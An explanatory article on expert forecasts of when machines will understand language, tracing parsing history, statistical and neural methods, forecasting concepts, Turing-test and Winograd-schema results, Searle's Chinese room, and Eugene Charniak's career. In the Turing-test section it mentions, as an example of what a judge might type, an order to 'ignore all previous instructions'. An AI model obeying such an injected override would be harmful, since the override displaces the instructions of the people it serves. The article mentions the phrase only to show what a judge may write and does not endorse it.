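# Expert forecasts of when machines will understand natural language

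## How computers came to process language, and what a timeline is

Natural language understanding is a machine's ability to grasp what ordinary speech or text means. Since the 1950s, people have asked researchers in computational linguistics, the field that builds and studies computer models of human language, when machines will have this ability. Their answers have ranged from a few years to several centuries. Eugene Charniak, a computer scientist at Brown University who spent much of his career on programs that analyze grammar, reportedly thought it would take around a century.

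Forecasters' estimates of when machines would understand language depended a good deal on the kind of program they worked with. Until the late 1980s, most researchers wrote the rules of language into their programs by hand. From about 1990 they had programs collect statistics from text that linguists had marked up, and during the 2010s they turned to neural networks that learn by predicting words.

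### What a parser does

Computational linguists spend most of their time on tasks much narrower than understanding, such as translating a sentence, finding an answer in a passage, or marking which words in a news story name people. Natural language processing, the engineering side of the field, consists largely of such tasks. One of the oldest is parsing, in which a program works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Researchers cared about parsing because structure gives a first indication of who did what to whom. Charniak, in *Six Topics in Search of a Parser* (1981), used the example of Jack pushing a button. A program has to work out that Jack did the pushing whether the sentence is active or passive.

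Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook of the field, borrow a line from Groucho Marx: "I shot an elephant in my pajamas." It has two structures, which brackets can show:

- I [[shot an elephant] [in my pajamas]]: the shooter was wearing the pajamas.
- I [shot [an elephant [in my pajamas]]]: the elephant was wearing them.

A parser finds these structures by applying a grammar, a list of rules for building larger phrases out of smaller ones. Under one rule, a sentence consists of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. Two other rules allow a phrase like "in my pajamas" to extend a verb phrase or a noun. Both fit here, so the parser returns two parse trees, or diagrams of the structures, and nothing in the grammar favors either. The individual words don't settle it, because none changes its meaning between the two readings, as *Analyzing Sentence Structure*,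 a chapter in the guide to the NLTK programming toolkit, points out. People decide from what they know about elephants and pajamas, so quickly that Groucho's next line, in which he wonders how the elephant got into the pajamas, comes as a surprise.

Longer sentences make this much worse. A sentence of this kind has 2 possible structures with one such phrase at the end, 5 with two, 14 with three, 42 with four and 132 with five. Most of these structures give absurd readings that people never notice. Jurafsky and Martin analyze a news sentence about President Kennedy preparing an address "over nationwide television and radio", and show that those words could grammatically describe the American people or the night. A program cannot rule out absurd readings unless somebody gives it a method for doing so, and the three approaches differ mainly in the method researchers tried.

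### Hand-written rules and knowledge, 1950s to 1980s

The earliest work was on translation. Researchers on both sides of the Cold War wanted to read each other's science, and they hoped computers could translate Russian or English just as they had helped break wartime codes. Manning (2022), in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, describes the systems of the 1950s and 1960s as little more than word-by-word dictionary lookup, with some simple rules for word endings and word order, though their promoters announced them with great fanfare.

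Demonstrations became much better in the 1970s. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU and Bill Woods's LUNAR were fairly sophisticated at handling syntax and working out what pronouns and descriptions referred to. A few such programs went into practical use for querying databases. A researcher could type a question in English and get a sensible answer, provided the question was about the small domain the programmer had described.

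To go beyond such small worlds, researchers tried to write down everyday knowledge. They stored it in "frames" or "scripts", descriptions of typical situations with slots to fill. Charniak's 1981 survey uses the example "a plane carrying 150 people". A program has a frame for air travel, with a slot for passengers and a note that air travel moves passengers to a destination. It also has an entry for "carry", with a note that the thing carried moves. By matching the two, the program puts the 150 people in the passenger slot, although the phrase doesn't contain the word "passengers".

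The same survey shows where this ran into trouble. "Call" can mean telephoning, shouting or matching a bet at poker, among other things. One proposal was to attach a small dictionary to each script, so that "call" would mean the bet whenever the poker script was active. But people play poker on trains, on the way to birthday parties, while eating hamburgers and talking about baseball, and then a great many scripts are active at once. Charniak wrote that he knew of no approach to choosing word senses that he found "encouraging, much less satisfactory". (He later went over to statistical methods himself.)

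The mood was similar six years later, when AI Expert's *Understanding Natural Languages* (1987) said that computers still understood language less well than young children. It blamed the huge amount of knowledge that even simple sentences require. For example, no rule of grammar determines what "it" refers to in "I am going to give it away." Someone who has a cat and finds a kitten means the kitten, but someone who has an old car and wins a new one probably means the old car.

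Parsing was also going badly, at least on unsimplified text. Marcus (1994), in *New Trends in Natural Language Processing*, reports an informal test from 1990 in which researchers gave some of the best American parsers newswire sentences of 13 words or fewer. Most of the parsers failed on more than 60 percent of them. In some cases the parser found too many candidate structures and had no way to rank them. In others it never found the right structure, because the grammar of English turned out to be so large. Adding staff did not obviously help, since the parts of a big grammar interact so heavily that nearly every large one was the work of a single person over many years. Someone extrapolating from that experience could easily have forecast a very distant date.

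### Statistics learned from annotated text, from about 1990

The alternative to writing rules was to count how often patterns occur in text. Brill and Mooney (1997), in *An Overview of Empirical Natural Language Processing*, note that statistical study of language had already been popular in the 1950s. By 1990, researchers had a lot of digital text, some of it with the grammar marked, which their predecessors had lacked. A treebank is a collection of sentences, each with its parse tree. Usually a program drafts each tree and a linguist corrects it. By 1994, according to Marcus, the Penn Treebank held 4.5 million words labeled by part of speech, about two-thirds of them also marked with at least a skeleton of sentence structure.

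A simple statistical parser takes its grammar from the treebank. It counts how often each rule occurs, turns the counts into probabilities, multiplies together the probabilities of all the rules in a candidate tree, and returns the tree with the highest product. The two trees for the elephant sentence differ only in the rule that attaches the pajamas, so the parser will attach every such phrase the same way, whatever the words are. It must therefore get at least one of "I saw the man with the hat" and "I saw the planet with the telescope" wrong.

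Parsing became much more accurate when the probabilities depended on context. The basic method correctly parsed about 35 percent of a set of fairly simple questions about getting around Cambridge, Massachusetts. Making each rule's probability depend on the rule above it in the tree raised this to about 50 percent, and adding the likely parts of speech of the next few words raised it to 87.5 percent. Marcus also describes a method built specifically for the pajamas problem. It compares how strongly the preposition goes with the verb and with the noun, and it chose correctly about 80 percent of the time on newswire text, while people given the same information did so 85 to 87 percent of the time.

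A researcher in the mid-1990s could measure real progress. Programs labeled parts of speech with 95 to 97 percent accuracy, a task that most of the field had thought intractable ten years earlier. The newer parsers got the whole structure right on the first try for 60 to 80 percent of sentences from sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*. Charniak (1997), in *Statistical Parsing with a Context-Free Grammar and Word Statistics*, observed that parsers learned from a treebank were often the best that any method could produce. Broad-coverage machine translation followed, and most people first encountered it in Google Translate, which launched in 2006.

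The same researcher had reasons to be cautious about understanding. Early attempts to learn the structure of language from raw text had mostly failed, so progress depended on paying linguists to annotate more of it. Each system did only one job. Scores could also overstate a parser's accuracy. Marcus points out that a parser that misplaces one bracket out of 33 scores 97 percent by brackets but still gets the sentence wrong. Even a correct tree for the elephant sentence contains nothing about why a person might shoot an elephant or what happens to the elephant afterwards.

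### Neural language models, from the 2010s

A neural network for language represents each word as a long list of numbers, and training adjusts the numbers until words with similar uses have similar lists. From about 2013 this improved results, though the tasks stayed the same. Manning dates the bigger change to 2018, when researchers began to train very large networks on plain text with no annotation. The training program hides a word, has the network predict it, and adjusts the network a little after each mistake, billions of times. A program trained like this to predict words is a language model. Grammar, word meanings and facts about the world all improve the predictions, so the network learns a good deal of each.

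Most of these models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that doesn't require programmers to specify grammatical units such as noun phrases. At each position in the text, it computes an average over the other positions, weighted by their relevance, and it repeats this through many layers.

Specialists generally did not foresee how capable transformers would become. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers about those years. Thomas McCoy recalled his team deciding in 2017 that transformers were "clearly just a flash in the pan". Ray Mooney thought the design was conceptually wrong for language, and still does, but had not realized what it could do with enough data. Sam Bowman said that after Google released its model BERT in 2018, people commonly assumed transformers would not get much better without new breakthroughs. In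 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which was more than 100 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. Christopher Callison-Burch tried it on his former students' dissertation topics and thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. Yejin Choi studies common-sense reasoning, the everyday inferences that speakers leave unsaid. She found that about two-thirds of GPT-3's common-sense knowledge was good, while GPT-2's had been close to useless. ChatGPT followed in November 2022.

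General chatbots became able to parse sentences on request, a task that had occupied much of the field for decades. In *Large linguistic models* (2023, revised 2025), Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes gave four models 30 newly written ambiguous sentences and asked for a syntax tree for each reading. All four recognized the ambiguity in one of these, "Eliza wanted her cast out", but only OpenAI's o1 drew trees that captured it. The linguistics blog Language Log later reported, in *GPT-5 can parse headlines!*, that GPT-5 drew both trees correctly for "They cancelled the ceremony to honor Tom Hanks".

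Language models still had odd gaps in their abilities. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) tested models on garden-path sentences, whose openings mislead the reader (the classic example is "The horse raced past the barn fell"). GPT-5 scored 46.8 percent on these and 93.7 percent on sentences without the misleading opening. People also struggle with garden-path sentences, so the low score is weaker evidence of a defect than it seems. By 2026 specialists were describing the models' command of language as very strong. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) credits them with "mastery in normal usage", and *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) cites research reporting that they generally outperform people on most linguistic tasks. Whether that amounts to understanding depends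 on the test used.

### Dates, medians and spreads

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated capability will arrive. The simplest timeline is a single date, which does not show how sure the forecaster is. The date may also be ambiguous, because some people give the year they think most likely, while others give a median, the year by which they think the capability is as likely as not to have arrived. A full timeline gives the probability that the capability will have arrived by each date, and the median is one point on that curve. The curve may never reach 100 percent, because a forecaster may not be certain that the capability will ever arrive.

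Suppose two researchers, Ada and Ben, both tell a reporter that machine understanding is "a century away". Ada means that her median is 100 years, with the same chance every year until it happens. If that yearly chance is p, then (1 − p)^100 = 0.5, so p is about 0.7 percent, and the probability of arrival within t years is 1 − 0.5^(t/100). Ben means that it cannot happen for 100 years, and that the yearly chance after that is the same as Ada's.

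| Years after the forecast | Ada's probability that it has arrived | Ben's probability that it has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 0% |
| 25 | 16% | 0% |
| 50 | 29% | 0% |
| 100 | 50% | 0% |
| 200 | 75% | 50% |

If the machine arrives in 25 years, Ben was wrong. Ada gave roughly a one-in-six chance of its arriving that soon, so the event counts somewhat against her forecast but doesn't refute it. The difference also matters to anyone deciding whether to prepare for such machines within 50 years. They heard the same words from both forecasters and couldn't tell that Ada saw a nearly 30 percent chance of the machine arriving by then. Even a clearly stated median wouldn't tell them this, since someone could share Ada's median but be certain that the machine will arrive within ten years of that date, and so agree with Ben that it won't arrive in the first 50 years.

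Forecasters also differ in where they get their numbers. An inside view is a forecast based on the causes at work in the particular case, as when a researcher lists what machines still can't do and estimates how long each missing piece will take. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argued that inside views tend to be too optimistic because they tie predictions to plans and scenarios. An outside view sets those details aside and is based on the record of similar cases or on past rates. LessWrong's *Inside Outside View* recounts an experiment in which Japanese students expected, on average, to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, as they had with similar work in the past.

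The outside view is easy to apply to an essay because each essay is much like the previous one. With a new technology, people can disagree about which earlier cases resemble it, with each side holding to its own comparison. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has called this stalemate "reference class tennis".

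## What would count as a machine understanding language

Two forecasters can agree about every past case and still give different dates for when machines will understand language, because they have different events in mind. A forecast needs a resolution criterion, an observable event that settles whether it came true, and the phrase "machines will understand language" doesn't specify one. Researchers have used it for at least four achievements: doing set language tasks as well as people, passing as a person in conversation, drawing the inferences a reader draws, and using words that actually mean something to the program. A program can achieve one of these without another. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, still convinces some judges that it is human, but it can't answer a question about a paragraph.

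### Doing set language tasks

A set task has a fixed kind of input, such as a passage with a question about it, and a fixed way of scoring the output. A machine understands language in this sense if it scores at least as well as people do. *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* gives an example based on a review of the Samsung Galaxy Note 20 Ultra phone that mentions its "5x optical zoom camera". The question is whether the phone has a 20x optical zoom. A program that only looks for matching words could easily answer yes, because both "20" and "optical zoom" appear in the passage, but the system Manning tried correctly answered no.

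Manning judged that by 2022 researchers could often train a system to do a fixed task as well as people do on average. That left open how many tasks a system had to master, and researchers kept adding harder ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Google, instead uses questions that people can typically answer in about a minute without special knowledge. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of several leading models had got wrong. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The exam has 136 families of four questions, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but need the same reasoning. Four people tried each original, and the researchers kept it only if at least three answered correctly.

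The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. People answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, so the best models did better by the ordinary measure, even though the researchers had picked the questions for being easy for people and hard for models.

Kelly and colleagues also used a much stricter measure, the chance that a model gives four correct answers to each of the four questions in a family. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of the six answers, drawn at random, are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. The family's score is the product of these chances for its four questions. A model that gives 23 right answers out of 24 has an ordinary accuracy of 96 percent, but its family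 score is 33 percent, because the question with the mistake contributes 5/15 and the other three contribute 1 each.

GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average on this measure, 92.4 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 got 63.0 percent, although 91.2 percent of its individual answers were correct. Refusals to answer lowered its score by about four points. When the 12 best models made any mistakes in a family of four questions, they usually missed only one. A model that can always do three versions of a task evidently has the ability but doesn't apply it every time. Kelly and colleagues didn't have people answer the same question repeatedly, so the exam doesn't measure how consistent people are.

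Most of the remaining errors had little to do with language. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, mainly because models misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. A model may understand the question about the mugs but still miscount them. On the strict measure, the top nine models scored 83 to 97 percent on text-only families and 64 to 89 percent on families with pictures. More reasoning time helped much less with pictures. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on mathematical and symbolic tasks from 55.1 to 97.5 percent, but its score on vision tasks only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent.

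### Passing as a person in conversation

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which, while the man pretends to be the woman. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the figures often quoted as the pass mark, fooling 30 percent of judges for five minutes, come from Turing's separate prediction about what machines would manage around the year 2000.

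In the version of the Turing test that most researchers now treat as standard, a judge chats with a person and a machine at the same time and then decides which one is the person. The machine passes if judges do no better than chance. The test is hard because the judge can write anything, including gibberish or an order to ignore all previous instructions, and the machine has to react as a person would.

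For a long time, no machine came close to passing the Turing test. According to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, ended in 2020 without anyone winning the grand prize. Even when the machine was a language model, judges in earlier three-way tests identified it more than 90 percent of the time.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the first clear passes. Jones and Bergen released initial results from the experiments in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each participant played eight five-minute rounds, four as the judge and four as the human whom the judge was trying to identify. Some models received only background about the game and a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted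 young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen later ran a 15-minute version with 205 new participants, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

| System | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
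| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human far more often than they picked the real people it competed against. ELIZA's low scores show that the judges weren't simply guessing. One objection is that the researchers told the models how to act. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs some instructions, and that a model without any would fail for a trivial reason, such as admitting that it is an AI. Their reply seems fair, but it means the models couldn't work out for themselves how to seem human.

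A newer test weakens the complaint. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that their human participants received and had it write its own role instructions. They ran the games in Finnish, expecting the model to do worse in a language with less training text. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided. The sample is too small to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart. Judges went wrong most often when they relied on style, for instance by taking colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author.

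Speech has been harder. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best system to be human in 37.8 percent of English conversations, compared with 86.7 percent for human speakers. The test used fairly old systems, including GPT-4o, so newer ones may do better.

It is less clear what passing the Turing test shows about understanding. Turing imagined judges asking about poetry, chess and arithmetic. In Jones and Bergen's games, judges made small talk in 61 percent of cases and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of being human, so a model has to appear much less knowledgeable than it is to pass. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, and intelligence only indirectly. Segersven and Henttonen think it measures whether someone can pass as a member of a particular community. They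 cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but was unconvincing about fear. A machine could therefore understand the whole conversation and still fail the Turing test.

### Drawing the inferences a reader draws

Writers leave out most of what their readers already know. A machine understands a text in this third sense if it can use common-sense reasoning to infer what the writer left out, as a competent reader would.

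In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of this ability that would be easier to score than Turing's. He named it after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen. In Winograd's second version, "advocated" replaces "feared", and "they" means the demonstrators. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only one or two words, where the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) lists further conditions. The sentences have to sound natural, ideally so natural that readers don't notice the ambiguity. They also mustn't give the answer away through simple facts about words. For example, a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they were pregnant"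 doesn't qualify, since pills can't be pregnant. Nor does one about a racecar that passes a school bus because "it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

The program is given one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and must identify what the pronoun refers to. Many shortcuts fail on this test. For example, a program that always picks the nearest noun will be right for one sentence of every pair and wrong for the other, so it will average 50 percent. People should get close to 100 percent.

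At a 2016 competition on Winograd schemas, no program did much better than chance. In 2018, systems built on Google's BERT still did no better on a related test than always giving the most common answer. In May 2019, Kocijan and others reached 72.5 percent accuracy on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another group had reached 90.1 percent. Anyone who had used Winograd schemas as their resolution criterion, as the organizers of one expert panel did, would have had to call the question settled within a few years.

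Yet Kocijan and co-authors write that solving the schemas is not a substitute for common-sense reasoning. The co-authors include Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped Levesque develop the challenge. Several of the objections came before the schemas were solved, though AI researchers often complain that skeptics raise the bar after every success. In 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, warned Davis by email that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one kind of sentence without addressing the general problem. The same year, the language researcher Ed Hovy predicted that a smart graduate student could solve the challenge, and Kocijan was a graduate student at the time of the 2019 result.

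Questions about a whole story are harder to game, because they can draw on many kinds of knowledge. *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, a chapter of a 2019 book by Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus (not the Marcus who reported on parsers in 1994), uses a scene from the children's book *Farmer Boy*. A boy named Almanzo finds a wallet full of money and asks a Mr. Thompson whether he has lost one. Mr. Thompson slaps his pocket, shouts that he has, snatches the wallet and counts the bills twice. The text doesn't state why he slapped his pocket, or whether he knew that the wallet was missing before the boy spoke. To work this out, a reader has to know that people keep wallets in their pockets, that they can drop things without noticing, that a hand can feel a wallet through cloth, and that people check urgently when they suspect they have lost something valuable. In November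 2018 Davis and Marcus tried simpler questions on a leading program. It got the amount of money right, but answered that Mr. Thompson had found the wallet.

Gary Marcus has also proposed using novels and films, with questions about what the characters want and why they act as they do. This is a good test because people can write questions about a new film, and no program will have seen the answers. The wallet story no longer has that advantage, because its questions and their explanations have been in print since 2019. A leading model of 2026 would very likely answer them correctly, but it may have already seen the answers.

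The exam by Kelly and colleagues gives some more recent evidence. Its 18 families of questions on reasoning and language cover topics such as everyday physics, cause and effect, and what a speaker implies without saying. The best models scored 88.9 percent on the strict measure, equivalent to perfect reliability on 16 of the 18 families. With so few families, the uncertainty range is wide, from about 72 to 100 percent. Some of the mistakes look like failures of reading. In 8 percent of wrong answers, across all subjects, a model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and overlooked a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. People make such mistakes too, and three of the four human volunteers named a real treaty when one question asked about an event that never happened.

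The best models now draw most of the inferences that readers draw from short texts. It is less clear that they can do the same with films, because a model that misjudges which way someone in a picture is pointing will sometimes misunderstand the scene, however good its common sense is.

### Having meaning or mental states at all

All the standards so far concern what a machine does. Some philosophers and linguists think that none of them captures understanding, because a machine could behave perfectly while its words meant nothing to it. Under this fourth meaning, a machine understands language only if its words are about something for the machine itself, as "hamburger" is about hamburgers for a person.

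The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument that running a program can't be enough for understanding in 1980. He had in mind programs that used scripts to answer questions about stories. In one of his examples, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. If asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a program with a restaurant script can answer no. Searle then imagined himself locked in a room with a large supply of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters in the rulebook, copies out the characters it prescribes, and passes them back. The rules are so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker, but he knows no Chinese, and following the rules doesn't teach him any. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position,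 because it also just manipulates symbols according to rules.

The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole, with its rulebook and stacks of paper, understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbols would have some connection to real hamburgers. Searle thought the cameras would only deliver more symbols.

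People disagree about whether understanding language consists of doing certain things or requires something further that the man in Searle's Chinese room lacks. Someone who agrees with Searle can't accept any test of behavior as proof of understanding, because Searle stipulates that the room passes them all. Segersven and Henttonen think Searle underrates how much competence fluent conversation takes. That is a reasonable point about how hard the room would be to build, but it doesn't answer his argument, which already assumes the room has that competence.

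In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a narrower argument about language models. They defined meaning as the relation between a form of words and what the speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language. They argued that a system that learns only from the forms can't learn this relation. As an illustration, they imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, sending each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows nothing about English or life on land but is excellent at spotting patterns. After a while it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders.

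The octopus can keep up a routine conversation. When the remaining islander describes a new catapult for coconuts, it can send back vague encouragement. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it doesn't know what to suggest. Bender and Koller gave a similar request to GPT-2, then a fairly recent model, and it produced fluent nonsense.

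Chatbots can now give sensible advice about bears, so anyone who took the octopus story as a forecast of what language models would be able to say was wrong. This is weaker evidence against the claim about meaning, because chatbots have trained on countless descriptions of bears and sticks, while the octopus had only two people's messages. Many current models have also trained on images, and the argument doesn't cover those. For the same reason, it gives no date for when machines in general will understand language.

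In *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, Manning proposes that people understand a word to the extent that they can connect it with other things, whether objects or other words. In his example, someone who has held a shehnai, an Indian wind instrument, has some idea of what the word means, and someone who has also heard one has a better idea. A person who has only been told that it resembles an oboe also understands the word a little, and may know things about its place at weddings that the person who has held one doesn't. By this definition, language models clearly learn meanings from text alone, although incomplete ones. Because the definition makes understanding a matter of degree, someone who uses it would need to specify how much understanding a forecast requires.

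Researchers were evenly divided on whether a model trained only on text could understand language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who had recently published at least two papers in the field's main venues. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and received 327 responses, from about 5 percent of those eligible. Of those who took a side, 51 percent agreed that some model trained only on text, with enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". For a model that also had access to images or other kinds of data, 67 percent agreed.

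The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined, and respondents were told to use the definition they thought the field should use. The split may therefore partly reflect different definitions. Answers also varied by location and gender. In the United States, 61 percent of respondents agreed that text-only models could understand language, compared with 31 percent in Europe. Among men, 58 percent agreed, compared with 37 percent of women. Americans made up 58 percent of the sample but only 35 percent of the members of the field's main professional association, so a more representative sample might well have shown a majority disagreeing.

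Only 36 percent of respondents agreed that text-only tests could, in principle, measure how well a model understands language. Some apparently thought that a model could learn to understand language from text but that no text-only test could show that it had done so. Because the statements used "could" and set no deadline, someone who agreed might have expected machine understanding to take a century.

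### Is language understanding "AI-complete"?

Some researchers avoid choosing a test by saying that language understanding is AI-complete, meaning that it is as hard as building human-level AI. If so, a forecast for one is more or less a forecast for the other. The usual argument for AI-completeness is that people can talk about anything, so following a conversation about a divorce, a chess game or a proof requires knowing something about marriage, chess or mathematics. Turing made a similar point when he claimed that his game could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavor".

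The term imitates "NP-complete", which has an exact meaning in the theory of computation. A problem is NP-complete if its solutions are easy to check and if every other problem with easily checked solutions can be turned into it by a fast procedure, called a reduction. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them. Computer scientists have proved that thousands of problems are NP-complete.

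Nobody has shown anything comparable for language. A reduction would be a method for turning a machine that understands language perfectly into one that can do everything else people do. The most natural candidate is to teach the machine in words, like a student. That might work for law or algebra, but it seems less promising for skills that people don't learn from explanations, such as judging distances or keeping their balance. Without such a method, the argument often amounts to saying that language and human-level AI must be equally hard because both are very hard.

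The term "AI-complete" is also ambiguous in a way that matters for timelines. It can mean that nobody will solve a problem before human-level AI exists, or that anyone who solved it could quickly build human-level AI from the solution. Someone might accept the first claim about flawless translation, for example, and still doubt that a perfect translation program would help much in building a robot plumber.

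Recent results give each side some support. Systems that began as language models now do advanced mathematics and programming. Kelly and colleagues mention a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest and progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This is roughly what we would expect if learning language brought much of the rest of intelligence with it. But some of the same companies' models also miscount coffee mugs. If human-level AI includes seeing as well as people do, a machine can make a lot of progress with language without reaching human level.

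If "understanding language" means following any conversation as well as any competent person could, then by definition it requires most of what people know and can do. Forecasters who use the phrase this way should expect language understanding to arrive late, but those who mean passing the tests above should not, because machines passed several of them while still lacking ordinary human abilities.

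### One forecast under each meaning

Suppose a researcher predicted in 1990 that machines would understand language within a century. The table shows the status of that forecast in December 2026. The fourth meaning of "understand" has three rows because Manning, Bender and Koller, and Searle disagree about what meaning is.

| What "understand language" means | Status of the forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
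| Doing set language tasks | Met for most short written tasks; partly met if the machine must be right every time | About 2022 for many single tasks |
| Passing as a person in conversation | Met in short written chats; not met in the speech test | 2025 in English, 2026 in Finnish |
| Drawing a reader's inferences | Met for Winograd schemas; partly met for stories and films | November 2019 for Winograd schemas |
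| Having meaning, as a network of connections (Manning) | Met, with gaps | By 2022 |
| Having meaning, as a link between words and what speakers intend (Bender and Koller) | Unmeetable for a system that learns only from text; open for others | None |
| Having meaning, as a mental state (Searle) | Unmeetable by running a program alone | None |

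## Eugene Charniak's view and his reasons

The century forecast is attributed to Charniak, but no dated statement of it by him has come to light, so it is hard to score. Suppose he meant a median of 100 years, with the same chance every year, and that machines came to understand language around 2022, judged by set language tasks. If he made the forecast in 1990, it implied about a 20 percent chance of this happening by 2022, and if he made it in 2011, only about 7 percent. He may also have meant something more demanding than set tasks, in which case he could still turn out to be right.

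There is much better evidence of why Charniak thought the problem was hard. He worked on it for about fifty years and completely changed his methods in that time.

### Stories and sprinklers

Charniak grew up in Chicago and took a degree in physics. According to Brown CS's *The Nature Of Life, The Nature Of Thinking*, a profile written for his retirement, he became interested in AI after reading about a program that played checkers. An article by Marvin Minsky, one of the field's pioneers, then persuaded him to apply to MIT, where he started working on language in Minsky's lab. His 1972 doctorate was on understanding children's stories, according to Wikipedia's *Eugene Charniak*. In *Organization and Inference in a Frame-Like System of Common Sense Knowledge* (1975), he worked on how to store the everyday knowledge that such stories leave unstated.

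In the retirement profile he explained the difficulty with a conversation at home. He looks out of the window and says that it must have rained last night. His wife says no, she turned on the lawn sprinkler. Anyone can follow this, but it takes several inferences:

1. Charniak isn't reporting rain that he saw. "Must have" signals a conclusion, so he has seen something that suggests rain.
2. Rain makes the ground wet, so he probably saw wet grass, although neither of them mentions anything wet.
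3. His wife's "no" means that it didn't rain. She isn't denying that the grass is wet.
4. Sprinklers also make grass wet, so she is giving another explanation for what he saw.
5. Once he knows about the sprinkler, the wet grass is no longer much of a reason to think that it rained.

A program that lacked the fact about sprinklers could not connect her reply with his remark. Charniak tried for years to write programs that went through these steps, but neither he nor anyone else succeeded. He said that by 1990 he had reached "the end of my tether".

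### Why he gave up on hand-written rules

Charniak and his early colleagues knew about machine learning but decided against it. They reasoned that people are smarter than computers, so a person should be able to teach a computer better than it could teach itself. Looking back, he still called this "a very good argument" and said it wasn't obvious where it went wrong. One likely weakness is that people use everyday knowledge easily but find it very hard to write down. For example, few people would think to tell a student that sprinklers make grass wet.

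He also came to think he had been using the wrong mathematics. In Brown University's *Charniak gets lifetime award* (2011), he says he and many others took a "false track" by assuming that the field's mathematics was based on logic. The last step of the sprinkler conversation shows one reason logic fits badly. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more facts are added. A program with the rule "if the grass is wet, it rained" would still conclude that it rained after the wife's reply, unless a programmer had written an exception for sprinklers. Garden hoses, dew and burst pipes would need exceptions too.

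Probability handles this step without exceptions. Suppose it rains on 20 percent of nights, the sprinkler runs on 10 percent, the two are independent, and the grass is wet whenever either happens and dry otherwise. The grass is wet on 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28 percent of mornings. Someone who sees wet grass should put the chance of rain at 20/28, or about 71 percent. If they then learn that the sprinkler ran, they should go back to 20 percent, because the sprinkler would have wet the grass whether or not it rained. But this calculation is easy only because a person picked out the three relevant facts beforehand. A program following a real conversation would have to find them among everything else it knows.

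Several people pushed Charniak toward probability. At a 1988 meeting of DARPA, the US military's research agency, a colleague told him probability was the right way to think about language. At Brown, the mathematician Stuart Geman had ideas about using it in AI, and Mark Johnson showed him work in which computers learned grammar from large amounts of text. Charniak had never taken a course in probability, so he started reading about it.

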